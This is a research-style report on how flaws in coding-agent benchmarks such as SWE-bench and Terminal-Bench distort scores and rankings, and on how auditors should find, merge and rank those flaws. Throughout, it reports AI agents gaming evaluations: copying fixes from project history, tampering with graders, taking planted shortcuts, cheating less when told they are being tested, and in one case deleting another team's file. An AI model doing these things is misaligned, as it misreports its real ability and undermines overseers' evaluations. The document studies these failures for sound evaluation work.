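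Wang and colleagues' exploit for SWE-bench Pro replaced files used in grading, but in ordinary runs the violations were mostly agents reading the answer in the project's history. Similarly, in Shao and colleagues' suspicious traces from SWE-bench Verified and Pro, every supported case involved exposed answers or hidden files, and none involved the scoring software. Programmers normally look through a project's history as they work, so an agent can come across the fix without planning to cheat. Tampering with a grader takes more planning and is harder to mistake for legitimate work.

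### Do newer models cheat less?

How often AI agents cheat varies widely between models. In a test by the AI safety company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. News reports in December 2026 that the latest models cheat less, including *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) on TechRadar, are very probably based on this test.

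The wide range suggests that cheating doesn't simply fade as models improve. The rates also don't translate directly into benchmark scores, because Gray Swan counts some behaviour unrelated to a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using.

A low rate in a test like this might also mean that the model recognised that it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (Peralice, 2026) examined this in an environment with a deliberate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with the statement that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same statement barely changed the rate for Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

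Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with known flaws, for which Peralice had raised the target score. These findings come from a few days' work and are described in the post as tentative. But if the pattern holds, tests with planted shortcuts will underestimate how often such models exploit accidental ones.

The advantage of planting shortcuts is that researchers know exactly what to look for. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) modifies the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 to give agents opportunities to read a hidden solution or the tests. Researchers can then reliably detect when agents use those shortcuts across many tasks, but they learn nothing about flaws they didn't plant.

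### The flaw and the model together

The evidence suggests that a flaw's exploitability, unlike its reach, depends on the model and the conditions as well as on the flaw itself. With the eight exploit descriptions that Zeng and colleagues supplied, Claude Opus 5 broke every task in their sample, while Gemini 3.1 Pro broke fewer than half. The flaws were identical, so the difference came from what each model could or would do with them.

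Agents don't always exploit the flaws they are able to exploit. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke 95% of the Terminal-Bench tasks when it had the grader's code and an instruction to cheat. Without such an instruction, it attempted to cheat on only 13% of the Cybench puzzles. Some models solve tasks legitimately even when told not to. In Bercovich and colleagues' attacks, 1,027 of Claude Opus 4.6's 2,146 passes were legitimate solutions, compared with 38 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1,533.

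Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between how capable a model was and how often it attempted to cheat, which suggests that auditors can't infer one from the other. A model's capability determines which flaws it could exploit, but its training and instructions strongly affect whether it does.

The environment still matters a great deal. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a more general collection. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* mentions that agents could see the scoring function on RE-Bench, which may partly explain the difference. The true difference may be smaller, because people inspected every run on the affected RE-Bench tasks, whereas on HCAST METR relied on another model to flag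 suspicious runs.

Training on flawed environments can make agents more likely to exploit the flaws. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever it did before a successful grade, and if the grader has a flaw, exploiting it earns the same reward as solving the task. When the flaw is in the shared harness rather than in a single task, the agent can exploit it on every task, so it has many more chances to discover the trick and gets many more rewards for repeating it. A flaw's reach should therefore matter even more in training than in testing, although none of the studies here measured this directly.

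According to *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that agents in its own training runs looked for answers in ways the company hadn't intended. Kouremetis and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which reinforcement learning made models more sensitive to what a grader prefers than to what users or developers intend. Learning to cheat may also have effects beyond benchmarks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

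Training can presumably also lower u, which may explain the low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. Either way, an estimate of u goes out of date when a new model appears. GPT-5.1 Codex committed violations on two of its 104 SWE-bench Pro tasks. An auditor who had seen only those runs might reasonably have called the exposed project history a minor problem, but GPT-5.6 Sol later committed violations on 71 of 104 tasks.

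## When do many single-task bugs change the result?

Many single-task bugs can change a benchmark's result when most of them shift scores in the same direction, when the leading models are within a point or two of each other, or when models already pass so many tasks that broken tasks make up much of what they still fail. Several well-known benchmarks for coding agents now meet at least one of these conditions, and they are the best evidence against the claim that a few benchmark-wide flaws matter more than many single-task bugs.

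### Near the top of the scale

Suppose an agent scores 90% on a benchmark of 500 tasks, and 30 of the tasks (6%) have tests that no correct solution can pass. The agent fails 50 tasks, and the faulty tests cause 30 of those failures (60%). On the 470 sound tasks, it passes 450, or 95.7%.

If a share b of the tasks is unpassable and the agent scores s, those tasks account for b/(1 − s) of its failures. With 6% of tasks unpassable, that is 12% of the failures at a score of 50% and all of them at 94%, the highest possible score. The share rises because a better agent fails fewer of the passable tasks.

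Such bugs also hide differences between agents. A second agent that scores 92% fails 40 tasks, compared with the first agent's 50. On the sound tasks, though, it fails 10 and the first agent fails 20. The scores rank the two agents correctly but don't show that the better one makes half as many real errors.

An exploit that works on every task can add much less at this level. If the agent used one in 5% of its runs, regardless of how hard the task was, the earlier formula for false passes gives a gain of half a point on a score of 90%. The 30 unpassable tasks lower the agent's score by nearly six points.

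Single-task bugs often come to light only when agents become good enough to run into them. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code. After agents had nearly reached the maximum score, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20 (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026). On the corrected version, which has 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%. That gap is one task, so a single remaining bug could account for it.

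### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and OpenAI kept 500. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

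The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited sample. Models often fail tasks whose tests reject correct work, so a sample of tasks that a model fails will contain unusually many bad ones. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't review the other 362 in this audit. The sample would also have missed most tests that are too lenient, since o3 would usually have passed those tasks.

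Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for tests that are too strict. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and judged whether every reasonable fix would pass. On tasks that people had already assessed, the two models together caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. The models flagged 23% of the full benchmark. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best entries on the public leaderboard had solved, and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those entries had solved.

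Choosing items because models fail on them can have the same effect in other fields. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-Hard keeps images that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that 32% of the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard had no correct label among the accepted answers, compared with 11.1% in ImageNet itself. But it found no such increase in ImageNet-A, another set of difficult images, so the effect doesn't always occur.

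### Tests that are too strict

OpenAI divides most of the faults it found into two groups. "Narrow" tests, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, insist on one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests import a function with a specific name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that doesn't happen to use that name fails. "Wide" tests, in 18.8% of the tasks, check for something the description didn't ask for. One programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The task describes only the third, but the tests check all three. ("Wide" here has nothing to do with a flaw's reach.)

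Both kinds produce false fails, which lower scores and cost strong agents the most.

In the worst cases, the tests contradict the description. One task concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. A user wanted it to follow a standard for where programs store their data, and named the folder, but the tests require a different one. None of the 30 leading entries passed, but all 30 did when Aggarwal and Hu loosened the test.

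Aggarwal and Hu did the same for the other flagged tasks. A language model relaxed any requirement that the description left open, and they then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the requested change. Of these, 61% passed. Counting them as solved would add 33 to 60 tasks to each entry, with a median of 45, or nine percentage points.

The leading entries failed an average of about 128 of the 500 tasks, so overly strict tests may have caused about a third of their failures. That is an upper limit, because loosening a test also lets some bad patches pass. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tasks also passed.

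Some models pass even strict tests. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new option that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model named the option and roughly when the project had added it, which suggests the model remembered the project's release notes from training. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

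This weakens the argument that unpassable tasks at least affect every model equally. If only some models have seen the real fix during training, the broken tasks influence the ranking by rewarding memory rather than skill.

### Tests that are too lenient

Lenient tests produce false passes, which raise scores and help weak agents the most. Like strict tests, they therefore tend to narrow the gap between strong and weak agents.

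In *UTBoost*, an early study of lenient tests in SWE-bench, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests, then checked whether each agent's patch behaved like the human programmer's fix. They found lenient tests in 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong.

They also found defects in the code that reads test results from the log. These had caused errors in the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks, and correcting the defects exposed 79 wrong patches. The defects in this shared code affected ten times as many tasks as the weak tests did, but let through slightly fewer wrong patches. Correcting both problems changed the rank of 24.4% of the leaderboard entries at the time.

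*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead researcher, found far more weak tests. The team first added tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. They then had a language model write plausible but wrong patches, kept the ones that still passed, and wrote new tests to reject them. On 251 of the 500 tasks, the new tests rejected at least one patch that the original tests had accepted. They rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 entries (about one in five). Scores fell by 14.6 points on average. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

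Some of those rejections may be unfair. Yu, Cao and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 tasks required details of the human programmer's fix, and they corrected those tests by hand. If those 53 tasks keep their original tests, the average fall is 11.2 points. Other rejections are debatable. One task is to change how a program passes on a database password, and 25 patches failed a new test in which the password isn't text. The paper's summary of the request doesn't mention such passwords, so another auditor might reasonably call the new test too strict.

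### What happened to the rankings

The SWE-ABS study also ran the older UTBoost tests on the same 30 entries. These tests rejected patches on only 10 of the 500 tasks and lowered scores by 0.7 points on average, yet 24 of the 30 entries changed rank. This is good evidence that a few single-task bugs can alter a leaderboard. A flaw that affects every task might not change the order if every agent used it equally often.

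But most of those changes must have been small, because the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98 (1 would mean no change). Only 12 tasks separated first place from fifth, so correcting a few results was enough to reorder the top five. The stronger SWE-ABS tests reduced the correlation to 0.82.

Neither SWE-ABS nor Aggarwal and Hu's study measures the net error, because stricter tests can only lower scores and looser tests can only raise them. Comparing their results shows how much the ranking depends on which fault an auditor repairs. The table lists the top five entries in the SWE-ABS study. Starting ranks differ between the studies because Aggarwal and Hu used a later version of the leaderboard.

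| Entry | Original score | With stronger tests | With looser tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2%, 1st to 5th | 87.8%, 3rd to 1st |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4%, 2nd to 1st | 86.0%, 5th to 7th |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2%, 3rd to 8th | 87.6%, 6th to 2nd |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8%, 4th to 3rd | 84.4%, 6th to 10th |
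| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8%, 5th to 6th | 83.8%, 8th to 14th |

In four of the five cases, the entry moves up under one repair and down under the other. TRAE and Rovo Dev, for example, do best with looser tests and badly with stronger ones. Perhaps these agents tend to fix the exact case in the complaint and neglect related ones, so that a loose test would accept the fix and a strong test would reject it. Five entries are too few to establish that, but they show that two sets of bugs can partly cancel in the average score and still change the ranking.

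### The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives a better idea of the net effect, because its maintainers corrected errors in both directions. Buchanan and colleagues, in their November 2026 study, describe how the 28 revised tasks came from several sources. An earlier audit by the company Z.ai had identified 11, public bug reports supplied five more, and their own audit added 14. (Two tasks came from more than one source.)

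In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the tests didn't match. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, but its tests failed any agent that altered the database file, which the instructions hadn't forbidden. Twelve relied on a website or software package that had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight had problems with their environment, such as too little memory for even the reference solution to run reliably. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect.

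After the repairs, the tested agents' average pass rate rose on 17 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. Together these changes raised the score on the whole benchmark by about 4.2 points. Five tasks on which the tests had often rejected valid work account for 3.4 of those points. On one of them, which asks for a single program that works in two languages, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. The other 23 tasks add only about 0.8 points, because falls on some of them offset part of the gains on the rest.

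A count of 28 bugs therefore overstates how many mattered to the average. The largest fall was on a typesetting task, from 53% to 37%. Because the environment had not been set up properly, the old tests had nothing to compare the agent's work against and accepted bad answers.

The order of the 19 agents changed less than their scores. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 rose three places. Comparing a strong agent with a weak one would have led to the same conclusion in either version, but comparing two close competitors might not have.

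Z.ai had earlier changed the environments of all 89 tasks so that they worked properly with Claude Code. One problem was that a missing program crashed the agent. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai reported that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. This 5.5-point gain is slightly larger than the average gain from repairing the 28 tasks, though it concerns only one model.

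There are probably local bugs beyond those in the 28 tasks. In a separate audit for weak tests, *Every Benchmark is Broken*, by jonathanpgabor, describes a task outside the 28 that asks for a pattern to find certain lines in a log. The reference solution breaks the instructions by accepting some invalid internet addresses, and the tests don't check for this.

### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that began with all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, so its results represent that benchmark better than the 59.4% figure represents Verified.

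An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for closer review. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task and an OpenAI researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

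The faults include tests that are too strict, instructions that omit or contradict what the tests require, and tests that check too little. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which engineers gave as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish which tasks it considered broken, so outsiders can't check the labels or recalculate scores without those tasks.

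Models can pass some of the broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks were unpassable, no model could score above 70%, but the best model had already scored 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks are too easy, and models may have guessed or remembered what other broken tasks required.

Models may also have looked up the exact names and values that an overly strict test demands. As the previous section described, some agents found the human programmer's fix, which contains them, in the project's history. An honest agent might almost never pass such a task, while an agent that reads the fix passes it easily. The single-task bug therefore widens the score gap between honest agents and those that exploit the benchmark-wide flaw.

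SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a corrected version from another team, addresses both problems. Aggarwal and Hu report that the team collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because their tests were too narrow. The team also blocked websites that host code and hid files related to the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that closing off these sources of answers turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

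If that comparison covered all 731 tasks, the model's score fell by about 23 points, while revising 102 tasks can change a score by at most 14. The wide flaw would then have mattered more for this model than the local ones the team repaired, but a model that rarely looks for published answers would have lost much less.

Dan and colleagues went further in their own revision, SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026. They repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and removed another 89, which together make up about two-thirds of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. Dan and colleagues don't regard such small gaps between the strongest systems as differences in ability, and a two-task gap would be too small to rely on even if every task were perfect.

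### One cause or many?

The damage from many single-task bugs depends partly on whether the bugs are independent. Independent errors tend to average out as a benchmark grows, but errors with a common cause may not.

Most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro seem to have a common cause. Both benchmarks take their tests from real projects, where a programmer who fixes a bug usually submits tests along with the fix. Those tests only need to confirm that this particular fix works, so the programmer has no reason to make them accept every other correct solution or reject every wrong one. OpenAI and both studies that changed the tests give versions of this explanation, which accounts for both strict and lenient tests.

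The errors are also spread across projects. In each of the seven SWE-bench Verified projects with at least 20 tasks, Aggarwal and Hu flagged between 20% and 31% of the tasks. The rates would probably vary more if careless programmers on one or two projects were responsible. SWE-Bench Pro uses different projects and harder tasks, but Aggarwal and Hu still flagged 35% there. The SWE-ABS method lowered scores by 16.5 points on a sample of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, similar to the 14.6 points on Verified.

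SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, uses the same kind of source. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 SWE-Gym tasks with two families of AI models. For 963 of them (43%), both families judged that the tests reject a reasonable fix, and an actual rejected fix supported each verdict.

A bigger benchmark built the same way would therefore have the same problem. If strict tests affect 23% of 500 tasks, they will probably affect a similar share of 5,000. In this respect the bugs are like one widespread flaw that auditors have counted many times. But the method produces both false passes and false fails, so the total error is smaller than if every bug moved the score in the same direction.

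An agent usually has to exploit weak tests one task at a time, so they don't act as a single flaw the way the shared environment in SWE-bench Verified does. The main exception is looking up or remembering the original fix, which can supply the missing details for any task.

Maintainers also usually can't repair single-task bugs all at once. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing problems that two audits had flagged in 200 tasks. Some of the other repairs were more repetitive. For 223 tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files. Many of these files ran the whole project's tests when only a few were relevant, so a correct solution could fail because the grader ran out of time or memory. Each task had its own copy of the mistake, but these copies are better treated as a few shared errors than as 223 separate bugs.

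Errors in different benchmarks can also have a common cause. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, reappear in later benchmarks that reuse their questions, sometimes in many variants of the same question. An auditor who found 20 such variants would record 20 wrong answers that all came from one mistake.

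Terminal-Bench's tasks, by contrast, cover different kinds of work, and its defects range from missing web pages to insufficient memory, so most of the 28 repairs are probably unrelated. For any benchmark, an auditor can ask whether collecting another 500 tasks in the same way would produce the same kind of bug. If it would, the flaw is in the method, and its reach is the share of tasks it affects. In SWE-bench Verified, tests that are too strict affect about a quarter of the tasks, and tests that are too lenient affect perhaps half.

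## How should flaws be rated and ranked?

It is most useful to rank flaws by how much each one changes, or could change, the score. Severity labels are a poor substitute because most rating schemes leave out how many tasks a flaw affects. Ranking flaws by their expected effect on ordinary runs can produce quite a different order from ranking them by their worst case, so the right choice depends on what the score is for.

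### What the rating schemes measure

The instructions for BenchJack, the tool built by Wang and colleagues, list four severity levels without defining them, so the auditing model has to judge what counts as "high". The tool records the affected tasks separately from severity, so a medium flaw in one task and a medium flaw in all 500 get the same label, but readers can tell them apart by checking the full entry.

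*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* defines four severity levels for its tool, BenchGuard. A critical finding means that a task is impossible or fundamentally broken. A high one changes the grader's verdict on valid solutions, a medium one affects only some valid approaches, and a low one is an edge case. The auditing model also estimates the probability that each defect is real. BenchGuard labels a finding "confirmed" at 0.8 or above and drops it below 0.3. According to the paper, these probabilities are not calibrated, so "confirmed" means only that the model was confident.

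Auto Benchmark Audit, the tool in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, rates flaws on a scale from 0 to 2. The auditing model estimates how five experienced developers would do if they had the task's instructions but not the tests. If most of them could reliably write a solution that passes the tests, the score is 0, even if the work is hard. A score of 1 means they could work out what the tests require with some effort, and a score of 2 means expertise wouldn't be enough.

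The five-developer thought experiment works well for finding false fails but poorly for false passes, because all five developers pass if a grader accepts everything. The tool's instructions include checking for tests that are too broad, but the thought experiment doesn't help the auditor rate them.

The fourth scheme, BenchRisk, comes from risk management. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, and 196 possible remedies. Each of these failure modes has a severity between 0 and 1, in four bands from "marginally degraded" to "catastrophic". Its risk is its severity multiplied by its likelihood.

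The likelihood of each failure starts at 1, the worst case, and falls only if the benchmark's builders have adopted a remedy. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. The safety benchmark AILuminate restricts such runs. McGregor and colleagues estimate that this makes the failure 70% less likely, so the remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24.

| Scheme | What it rates | Scale | Where reach appears |
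|---|---|---|---|
| BenchJack | A flaw in one task or in all tasks | Low to critical, undefined | In a separate field |
| BenchGuard | A finding in one task | Low to critical, plus confidence | Nowhere |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | A finding in one task | 0 to 2 | Only in counts of affected tasks |
| BenchRisk | A general kind of failure | Severity × likelihood | At most implicitly, in severity |

BenchRisk comes closest to including reach, because its severity rating describes harm to the whole benchmark. A "catastrophic" failure could make the benchmark useless. But BenchRisk sets the starting severity for each general kind of failure, so the rating starts out the same whether a particular benchmark has exposed one answer or all of them.

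None of these ratings measures the effect on scores. ScienceAgentBench has 102 data-analysis tasks from several sciences, so a critical defect that makes one task impossible can lower a score by at most one point. Its maintainers later repaired problems that BenchGuard had flagged. The five scores that *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* reports from before and after the repairs changed by between −1.9 and +2.0 points, even though some of the original defects had made tasks unsolvable.

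BenchRisk's decimals can also look more precise than they are. Five members of McGregor's team independently checked which of the 196 remedies one benchmark had adopted, and all five agreed on 117 of them. The severities depend even more on judgement, so the difference between a risk of 0.24 and one of 0.30 probably means very little.

### What BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit found

BenchGuard gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment, and has it check whether they are consistent. In one ScienceAgentBench task, the instructions name one data file but the reference solution reads another. In another task, the agent must list drugs by their chemical structure, but the grader checks for drug names.

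The benchmark's authors confirmed 12 such defects, all of which had survived several rounds of human review. This is good evidence that the defects are real, but it doesn't show what share of all defects the tool finds, because the 12 came from the tool's own audit.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better check. Experts had independently revised 17 of its 50 questions, and *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* divides their changes into 24 issues. Five auditing models together found 20 of them, though the best single model found only 13. Another language model matched the findings to the experts' issues, and people checked every exact match that counted towards the result. The whole audit cost less than $15.

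Auto Benchmark Audit examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found a major issue, rated 2, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate ranged from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety and alignment.

Reviewers checked 56 of the major findings (54, according to an appendix). They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The tool also found 14 of 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had fixed independently. For that comparison, it could read records of agents' runs as well as the tasks.

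The 25.7% is therefore a rough estimate and could be too high or too low. If only 73% of major findings are right, the true share might be nearer a fifth. But the tool also misses a lot when it reads only the task files, as it did for this estimate. In SWE-bench Verified, it found major issues in 21 tasks, while OpenAI's engineers had found serious faults in 82.

A flaw's rating depends on the evidence available. On benchmarks that the tool audited both with run records and with just the files, only about half of the major issues it found with the records were also rated major from the files alone.

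### How the search method biases the results

Auto Benchmark Audit and BenchJack have both examined several of the same benchmarks, with very different results.

| Benchmark | Tasks with a major issue (Auto Benchmark Audit) | Tasks passed by BenchJack's exploit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 21 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 85 of 731 | 731 of 731 |
| OSWorld | 60 of 369 | 369 of 369 |
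| FrontierSWE | 4 of 17 | 17 of 17 |

These figures are compatible because the tools check for different flaws. The audits may also have used different versions of OSWorld, since Auto Benchmark Audit examined a revised one. Auto Benchmark Audit defines a finding as a gap between what the instructions tell the agent and what the tests require. A grader that shares an environment with the agent creates no such gap. If every task has clear instructions and fair tests, the tool can correctly report no findings even when one exploit passes every task.

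Reviewing one task at a time favours local bugs for another reason. BenchGuard audits each task in a separate model call and does not reason across tasks. If it finds a mistake in shared grading code, it cannot detect that the same mistake affects the next task. The flaw then either appears many times as a local bug or seems too minor to report in any one task.

BenchJack has the opposite bias, toward wide flaws. It starts with the harness and is instructed to build an exploit that works on as many tasks as possible. It also inspects individual tasks, but all eight of Wang and colleagues' flaw classes concern ways to get unearned credit, so none covers a test that requires a function name missing from the task's instructions. Because BenchJack looks for wide flaws, an auditor who used nothing else could easily conclude that they matter most.

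The remedy is to do both kinds of review. One careful reading of the harness covers every task, and checking a random sample of tasks for local bugs is enough to estimate how common they are.

### Can response patterns reveal a flaw in every question?

Fantastic Bugs, a 2025 method described by Stanford AI Lab, flags suspicious questions from models' results, without using the questions' text. It starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, where 1 marks a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. Models that do well overall should be more likely to answer a sound question correctly. If the strong models fail a question and the weak ones pass it, the answer key may be wrong.

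The method uses three statistics. Item–total correlation compares success on one question with the overall score. Inter-item correlation and the scalability coefficient measure whether models that pass one question tend to pass another. If the average score captures the ability being tested, and results on different questions are otherwise independent, no two questions should be negatively correlated. The method flags questions that violate such expectations, and experts review them.

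Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed. The three statistics caught different flawed questions, and none caught them all.

This method probably can't detect a flaw that affects all questions alike, because it works by finding questions that differ from the rest. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 30% of failed attempts on every question. The correlations all become weaker but stay positive, so no question stands out. If the grader accepts everything, every column contains only 1s and the correlations can't be calculated.

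An exploit can even make a benchmark look better. If only some models use an exploit that works on every task, a model that passes one question is more likely to pass the next, which is the pattern that sound questions should produce under the method. The exploit might show in the results if weaker models used it most, because they would pass hard questions that stronger models failed without it. But the method would then flag the hard questions, and a reviewer who read them would find nothing wrong with them.

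Looking for models with unexpected scores could be a better way to find flaws than looking for unusual questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before the benchmark was corrected and the second-highest afterwards. Anyone who knew how well it did on other mathematics tests would have had reason to suspect the benchmark.

Stanford AI Lab also tried having a language model read the questions, the answer keys and examples of models' answers. Human reviewers had found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, and about 28 of those (93.3%) were grading problems. The post gives the example of a grader that expects "4" and rejects "$4.00". The post doesn't break the grading problems down by cause, but if one rule like this caused most of them, then most of the 28 come from a single flaw in the grader. Reading the models' answers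 can reveal such a flaw even when the correlations don't.

### Merging the findings

Before ranking flaws, an auditor has to decide which findings describe the same one. BenchGuard's one-fix test is a good rule for this. It counts two findings as one flaw if fixing one would make the other disappear. Conversely, the split test counts them as separate flaws if somebody could fix one and leave the other.

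Merging findings that describe the same problem can make a list much shorter. In the BIXBench audit, 272 findings did not exactly match any of the experts' issues. Reviewers judged 24 of these to be strong evidence of an inconsistency, but those 24 described only five distinct problems, most of which all five models had reported.

BenchGuard applies the one-fix test only within a task. An auditor should also apply it across tasks, where it can make a bigger difference. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* reports a major issue in 115 of 116 tasks in the benchmark PrefCleanBench and in 197 of the 200 tasks it checked in BenchmarkCards. Rates this high suggest a shared cause in each benchmark, and counting each task separately would make a single flaw look like more than a hundred.

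Suppose an audit of an invented benchmark with 500 software tasks produces 380 findings:

- Three findings concern the environment that the agent and the grader share. The agent can replace programs the grader runs, edit its test files and overwrite its score file.
- In 300 tasks, the project's history still contains the human programmer's fix.
- In 75 tasks, the tests are too strict and reject some correct solutions.
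- The harness loses the results of 2% of successful runs and records them as failures.
- One task has tests that accept any submission.

The first three findings are one flaw, because grading in a separate, clean environment would fix them all. The 300 findings about project history are also one flaw if the same script prepared every project. The 75 strict tests are harder to classify. The builders took them all from the original programmers, so they have a common cause, but somebody has to rewrite each one.

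Applied literally, the one-fix test therefore leaves 79 flaws. If the strict tests reject 40% of correct solutions and the honest pass rate is 60%, each one lowers the score by only 0.048 points. Listed separately, they would fill the bottom of the ranking, although together they lower the score by 3.6 points. It is better to group them by cause when estimating the damage and to note separately that they need 75 repairs.

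### Ranking five flaws

Next, the auditor lists the tasks each flaw affects and tests the flaw's effect. For the shared environment and the project history, the auditor builds an exploit and counts how many tasks it passes. For the strict tests, the auditor submits correct solutions written in different ways and counts how many fail.

Records of ordinary runs then show how often agents use each exploit. If nobody finds a case in n runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the usual approximation for a 95% upper limit. So if a search of 300 runs finds no cases, agents could still be using the exploit in 1% of runs, even if the search missed nothing.

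The table below applies the earlier effect formulas to these numbers. The expected effect assumes an honest pass rate of 60% on all tasks. The worst case is the largest change the flaw could make to any agent's score. For an exploit, this is the gain for an agent that would otherwise solve nothing and uses the exploit every time. For the strict tests, it is the loss for an agent that solves every task in a way the tests reject.

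| Flaw | Findings | Tasks affected | What the tests and run records show | Expected effect in points | Worst case in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | 3 | 500 | Exploit always works, used in 0.5% of runs | +0.2 (4th) | +100 (1st) |
| Fixes in project history | 300 | 300 | Copying works 90% of the time, used in 10% of runs | +1.8 (2nd) | +54 (2nd) |
| Strict tests | 75 | 75 | Reject 40% of correct solutions | −3.6 (1st) | −15 (3rd) |
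| Lost results | 1 | 500 | Loses 2% of passes | −1.2 (3rd) | −2 (4th) |
| Tests that accept anything | 1 | 1 | Every failed attempt passes | +0.08 (5th) | +0.2 (5th) |

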